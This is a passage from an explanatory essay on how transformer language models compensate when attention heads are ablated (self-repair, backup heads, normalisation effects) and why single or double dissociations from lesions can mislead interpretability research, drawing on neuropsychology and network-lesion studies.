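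"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair, in which the rest of the model makes up for a removed head's contribution, for many heads in the later layers of several model families. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, making up for anywhere from almost none of a head's contribution to more than all of it.

Part of this response involves no other head or feed-forward network. Before a transformer converts its final vector into scores, a step called layer normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its size. A useful head often points in the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector smaller. Dividing by a smaller number then makes everything that remains count for more. For a head in the last layer, the right token's score changes by

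$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

where *z* is the token's original score, $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct contribution, and *S* and *S′* are the sizes before and after the removal. Suppose the score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in size has made up for more than a third of the head's contribution.

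Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, averaged over many layers. Elsewhere they give the same figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they advise treating the figure as a rough guide. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked. But they disturbed only one or two neurons at a time, which probably changes the size of the final vector less than removing a head does.

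### Backups and counterweights

Suppose a head raises the score of the right answer by 10 points, and a later component responds to the head's output by lowering the score by 7. Removing the head also removes the 7-point reduction, so the final score falls by only 3. Under Rushing and Nanda's definition, those 7 points are self-repair, even though nothing has taken over the head's function. The head's net contribution in the intact model was 3 points, and the ablation measured that correctly.

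A backup head contributes more after the original head is removed, so the ablation understates how much the intact model relied on the original.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair comes from counterweights like the component that takes away 7 points. In four models that judged statements true or false, they weakened and then reversed the signal from the most important neurons and measured how 81 later components responded. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those worked against the signal. An emergency backup should hardly react until much of the signal has gone. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

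Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found this kind of opposition in intact models. In five of seven model families, layers tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, mostly in the first two thirds of the network.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured several responses at once in GPT-2 XL. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. When they removed ten retrieval heads, the rest of the model restored 0.97 points of the margin between the two names. Heads that normally suppress the favoured name accounted for 0.32 of this, all the other heads and feed-forward networks for 0.51, and normalisation for most of the remainder. The 0.51 is a net figure, so it may include the effects of other components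 that normally suppress the favoured name, as well as those of backups.

### Two heads that each look unimportant

Suppose heads A and B can both add support for the right name, and a rival name has 2 points of support. Head A adds 4 points to the right name. Head B acts later and adds points only if head A has added fewer than 4, making up the difference.

| Heads removed | A adds | B adds | Lead over the rival |
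|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Removing either head alone changes nothing, so a ranking based on single removals gives each a score of zero. Removing both causes a 4-point drop and reverses the answer.

GPT-2 small comes close to this on the same kind of sentence. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed three heads that supply the name, and the model's margin in favour of the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

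To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head twice, once in the intact model and once with a set *S* of heads already missing. They then rank the heads by the increase:

$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u)$$

In the example, removing B has no effect in the intact model but lowers performance by 4 points once A is removed, so B gets a high score. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by this score placed a known backup above another head about 94% of the time. The best ranking based on the intact model alone did so 67% of the time, and chance would give 50%. When Gong and colleagues first removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the 94% fell to about 40%. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

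Similarly, damage to both sides of the brain can destroy an ability when equally extensive damage to one side has little effect. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues described this difference in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain* and reproduced it in artificial networks.

Redundancy can make a head look specific when it is not. Suppose heads A and C each serve both copying and translation, but A has a backup only for translation and C has a backup only for copying. Removing A then destroys copying and spares translation, while removing C does the reverse. The experiment would correctly identify which head the model cannot do without in each task, but it would be wrong to conclude that A normally serves only copying and C only translation.

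The experiments on retrieval heads are open to this objection. Factual recall largely survived the removal of those heads, but recall is also the ability for which *The Hydra Effect* found strong self-repair. Some retrieval heads could therefore contribute to recall in the intact model even if removing them doesn't lower the scores. The objection may apply less to induction heads, since Rushing and Nanda remark that these heads and previous-token heads do not seem to undergo self-repair, though they call this observation anecdotal.

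The problem may also be worse in small models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing retrieval heads that contributed 0.5 points to the margin between the names. In the model with 410 million parameters, the margin ended up slightly larger than before the removal. In the model with 12 billion parameters, it stayed 0.38 points smaller. If removing a head from a small model does no harm, that is therefore only weak evidence that the head did nothing.

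### Needing a head and moving what it carries

Even a head with no backup may not perform the computation that fails without it. It might instead track the context or help write any short answer. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, June 2026) separated these possibilities with four tests.

1. Necessity: zero the head and check that the target task suffers more than every other task.
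2. Readability: train a simple classifier to identify the task from the head's output.
3. Repair: zero the head, then restore its normal output only while the model reads the prompt, or only while it produces the answer, and measure how much of the damage disappears.
4. Transfer: take the head's output from a prompt that asks for one computation, insert it into a prompt that asks for another, and check whether the model switches to the first computation.

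Quirke used versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons between numbers, properties such as odd and even, dates, and clock times, with questions about facts as a control. For each model and type of prompt, Quirke chose five heads by subtracting the largest damage to any other type from the damage to the target type. Removing the five heads caused a cleanly selective loss in 13 of 18 combinations, a broader loss in two, and a loss that was not selective in three. Classifiers could also identify the type of prompt from the selected heads' outputs, with an accuracy of 76 to 93%.

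In Qwen, removing the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on clock times and by at most 0.486 on any other type. Restoring the top head's output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing it. Quirke then moved that head's output from a prompt that added hours into one that subtracted them, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. It rose by even more, 1.338, in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation, so the head had moved general information about the source prompt rather than the addition itself.

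The main results list eight heads or sets of heads for which the damage from removal could mostly be repaired at the prompt. All eight failed the transfer test. In five cases, inserting the output barely changed the score of the source answer or lowered it, and in the other three, the effect was no more specific than in the controls. The eight cases are not fully independent, because two are sets of five heads that include a head also listed on its own.

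Restoring the output of Qwen's main arithmetic head during the answer repaired all the damage from removing it, while restoring it during the prompt repaired only 2%, so the head seems to help produce the answer rather than choose the operation. In a larger test that counted exact answers, removing the head lowered scores by about 9 points on arithmetic and by up to 10 on other prompts, mainly clock times. One of the 13 clean losses may therefore be clean only when measured by log-probabilities.

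Failing the transfer test is much weaker evidence than passing it, because the target prompt still states its own task in words and the inserted output has to override that instruction. Quirke found that a function vector raised Qwen's success on comparisons from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for a different task. The full transfer test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation.

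Some heads do pass a test of this kind. For example, the outputs of the concept heads moved a word's meaning from one translation prompt into another. Ablation alone could not have provided this evidence about what the heads carry.

### Double dissociations from one mechanism

Many theorists had read double dissociations as signs of modules, separate components that each perform a particular function. But in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) produced double dissociations by damaging a single network at random.

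Their network had learned to form the plurals of 2,280 English nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs, including 26 irregular nouns, such as "mouse", and 122 irregular verbs. It received the sounds of a word as 128 binary digits, plus two digits that specified either the plural or the past tense. The signal passed through one layer of 200 units to 160 output units, which gave the sounds of the answer. All the words used the same units, with no separate route for irregular words.

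Juola and Plunkett then damaged this network 1,065 times, each time deleting a different random 3% of the intact network's connections. They scored each damaged network on each class of word as a percentage of the intact network's score. Most lesions did moderate damage. A few badly impaired irregular nouns but left regular verbs in good condition, and a few did the reverse. Comparing one lesion from each extreme gives a double dissociation between equally severe lesions of the same network.

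The procedure made extreme results likely. The intact network got only 20 of the 26 irregular nouns right, so each noun was worth 5 points. And in 1,065 draws from a bell curve, the most extreme value usually lies more than three standard deviations from the average. Juola and Plunkett suggest that medical journals are selective in a similar way, because neurologists write up the rare patients with striking patterns, not the typical ones.

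This is consistent with the argument that a crossed result rules out a single shared resource. The network has one mechanism but about 58,000 connections, and each word depends on some of them more than others, so no single number can describe how much damage a lesion has done.

The simulation gives strong reason to distrust selective pairs found by searching many lesions, as in the aphasia experiments. It matters less when researchers choose two sets of heads by their function, test them on new prompts and find the same crossed pattern of losses in other models, because chance extremes would be unlikely to produce that pattern each time.

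*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) gives a reason to doubt that a selective loss reveals a separate part, even if the loss replicates. Plaut damaged a network that turned the spelling of words into their meanings, building on the models in *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993). Lesions to the connections from the spelling mainly impaired abstract words. Lesions to the "clean-up" connections, which adjust a rough meaning until it matches a known one, mainly impaired concrete words. Some individual lesions in either place had the opposite effect. The network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, so neither set was a module for abstract or concrete words.

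The average difference between the two places was real, and other researchers could reproduce it. It reflected a division between two steps of processing, and the two kinds of word depended on these steps to different degrees. Two sets of attention heads could differ in the same way, with each set performing a step that both abilities use.

Plaut's network had parts that did different things, but Plunkett and Bandelow's *Stochastic approaches to understanding dissociations in inflectional morphology* argues that double dissociations do not require even that much specialisation.

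### What the inference requires

*What can we infer from double dissociations?* (Dunn and Kirsner, 2003) was part of a debate on these questions in the journal *Cortex*. In 1988 Dunn and Kirsner had proposed a stricter standard, the reversed association, in which scores on two tasks rise and fall together across some conditions but move in opposite directions across others. Kadlec and van Rooij, who also took part in the debate, explain that this pattern is sufficient to infer at least two processes.

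The earlier invented example of list copying and capital cities meets this standard if the intact model scores 90% on both.

| State of the model | List copying | Capital cities |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion 1 | 10% | 80% |
| Lesion 2 | 55% | 25% |
| Intact | 90% | 90% |

From lesion 1 to lesion 2, copying improves and recall gets worse. From lesion 2 to the intact model, both improve. A single resource controlling both tasks could not produce this pattern if each score always rose or always fell as the resource grew, because the scores would then move in the same direction in every comparison or in opposite directions in every comparison.

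This version of the argument drops the assumption that damage never improves performance. That makes it useful for language models, where damage sometimes does. Any crossed result qualifies if the intact model beats both damaged models on both tasks. But Plaut's network shows that two processes need not be two modules.

Defenders of double dissociation mostly accept that a selective loss may not reveal a separate part. Davies, who never treated double dissociation as proof, replies that the network models add rival explanations, which researchers must compare with the modular account in each case. Some modellers go further and conclude that fully distributed networks do not produce valid double dissociations, and that apparent ones come from networks so small that a few connections have too much influence. Language models are far larger, but this argument does not settle the question for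 them, because removing one universal head can severely impair a model with a thousand heads.

Chater concludes that double dissociation has no general power to reveal the structure of the mind, although particular cases may be informative. A blister in one place can stop an athlete from throwing the javelin, and a blister in another can stop the athlete from putting the shot, but nobody would infer that the body has a separate part for each sport.

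### The lesioned microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the lesion method on a device whose design engineers understand completely. They simulated a chip from early home computers, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall each still started. Some removals stopped only one game. A researcher could have mistaken such a transistor for a part specific to Donkey Kong, but the chip has no part for any particular game. Its transistors perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and a game can fail alone because it relies on an operation that the other two don't need.

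Chater and Ganis made a related argument in 1991. After systematically damaging a simple electrical system, they concluded that double dissociations typically fail to reveal a system's modules, even when it has them.

The comparison with language models is limited because a chip is a general-purpose machine that reads each game from memory, while training shapes a model's heads to fit its data and could well produce specialised ones. The mistake about the transistor would still be easy to repeat with a head. Testing a fourth game that used the same operation would have exposed that mistake, so control tasks should include some that share individual steps with the target task. Simple arithmetic is a weak control for retrieval heads because it involves little searching. A better control would make the model search a long text without asking it to report what it finds.

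### Tests beyond removal

Researchers can check whether self-repair has protected a spared ability by removing the heads and freezing the likely backups, which means holding their outputs at their values in the intact model. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight known backups in GPT-2 small, the margin fell by a further 0.57. If translation survived the loss of the copying heads even with the likely backups frozen, there would be much stronger evidence that the copying heads are unimportant for translation. Freezing every later component would go too far, because it would also block the normal route by which an early head influences the answer. Freezing the same number of random heads would show how much harm freezing does by itself.

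Restoring heads can test the division between two sets more directly. A researcher would remove both sets, confirm that both abilities fail, and then put back one set at a time. If the sets have separate functions, restoring the copying heads should bring back copying but not translation, and restoring the translation heads should do the reverse. In the example of heads A and C, which both serve both tasks, if C's backup covered copying and A could support translation alone, restoring A would bring back both abilities. If each task needed both heads, restoring each head could still bring back a different ability, because the backups would still be active. The researcher would therefore have to freeze the backups as well.

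A transfer test can then show what information the heads carry, provided it includes controls in which the two prompts share a task or an answer. It should also include target prompts that don't specify the task, so that the inserted output doesn't conflict with an instruction.

Researchers could answer Juola and Plunkett by measuring how often crossed results occur by chance. They could draw a thousand pairs of random head sets, matched to the two real sets by size and layer, and test every pair on both tasks. For each pair, they would record the smaller of the two advantages, because the weaker result limits how convincing the crossing is. Suppose translation scores 40 points higher after the copying lesion than after the translation lesion, and copying scores 30 points higher after the translation lesion than after the copying lesion. The smaller advantage is then 30 points. If 50 of the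 thousand random pairs matched or exceeded it, the estimated probability of such a crossing by chance would be 51/1,001, or about 5%.
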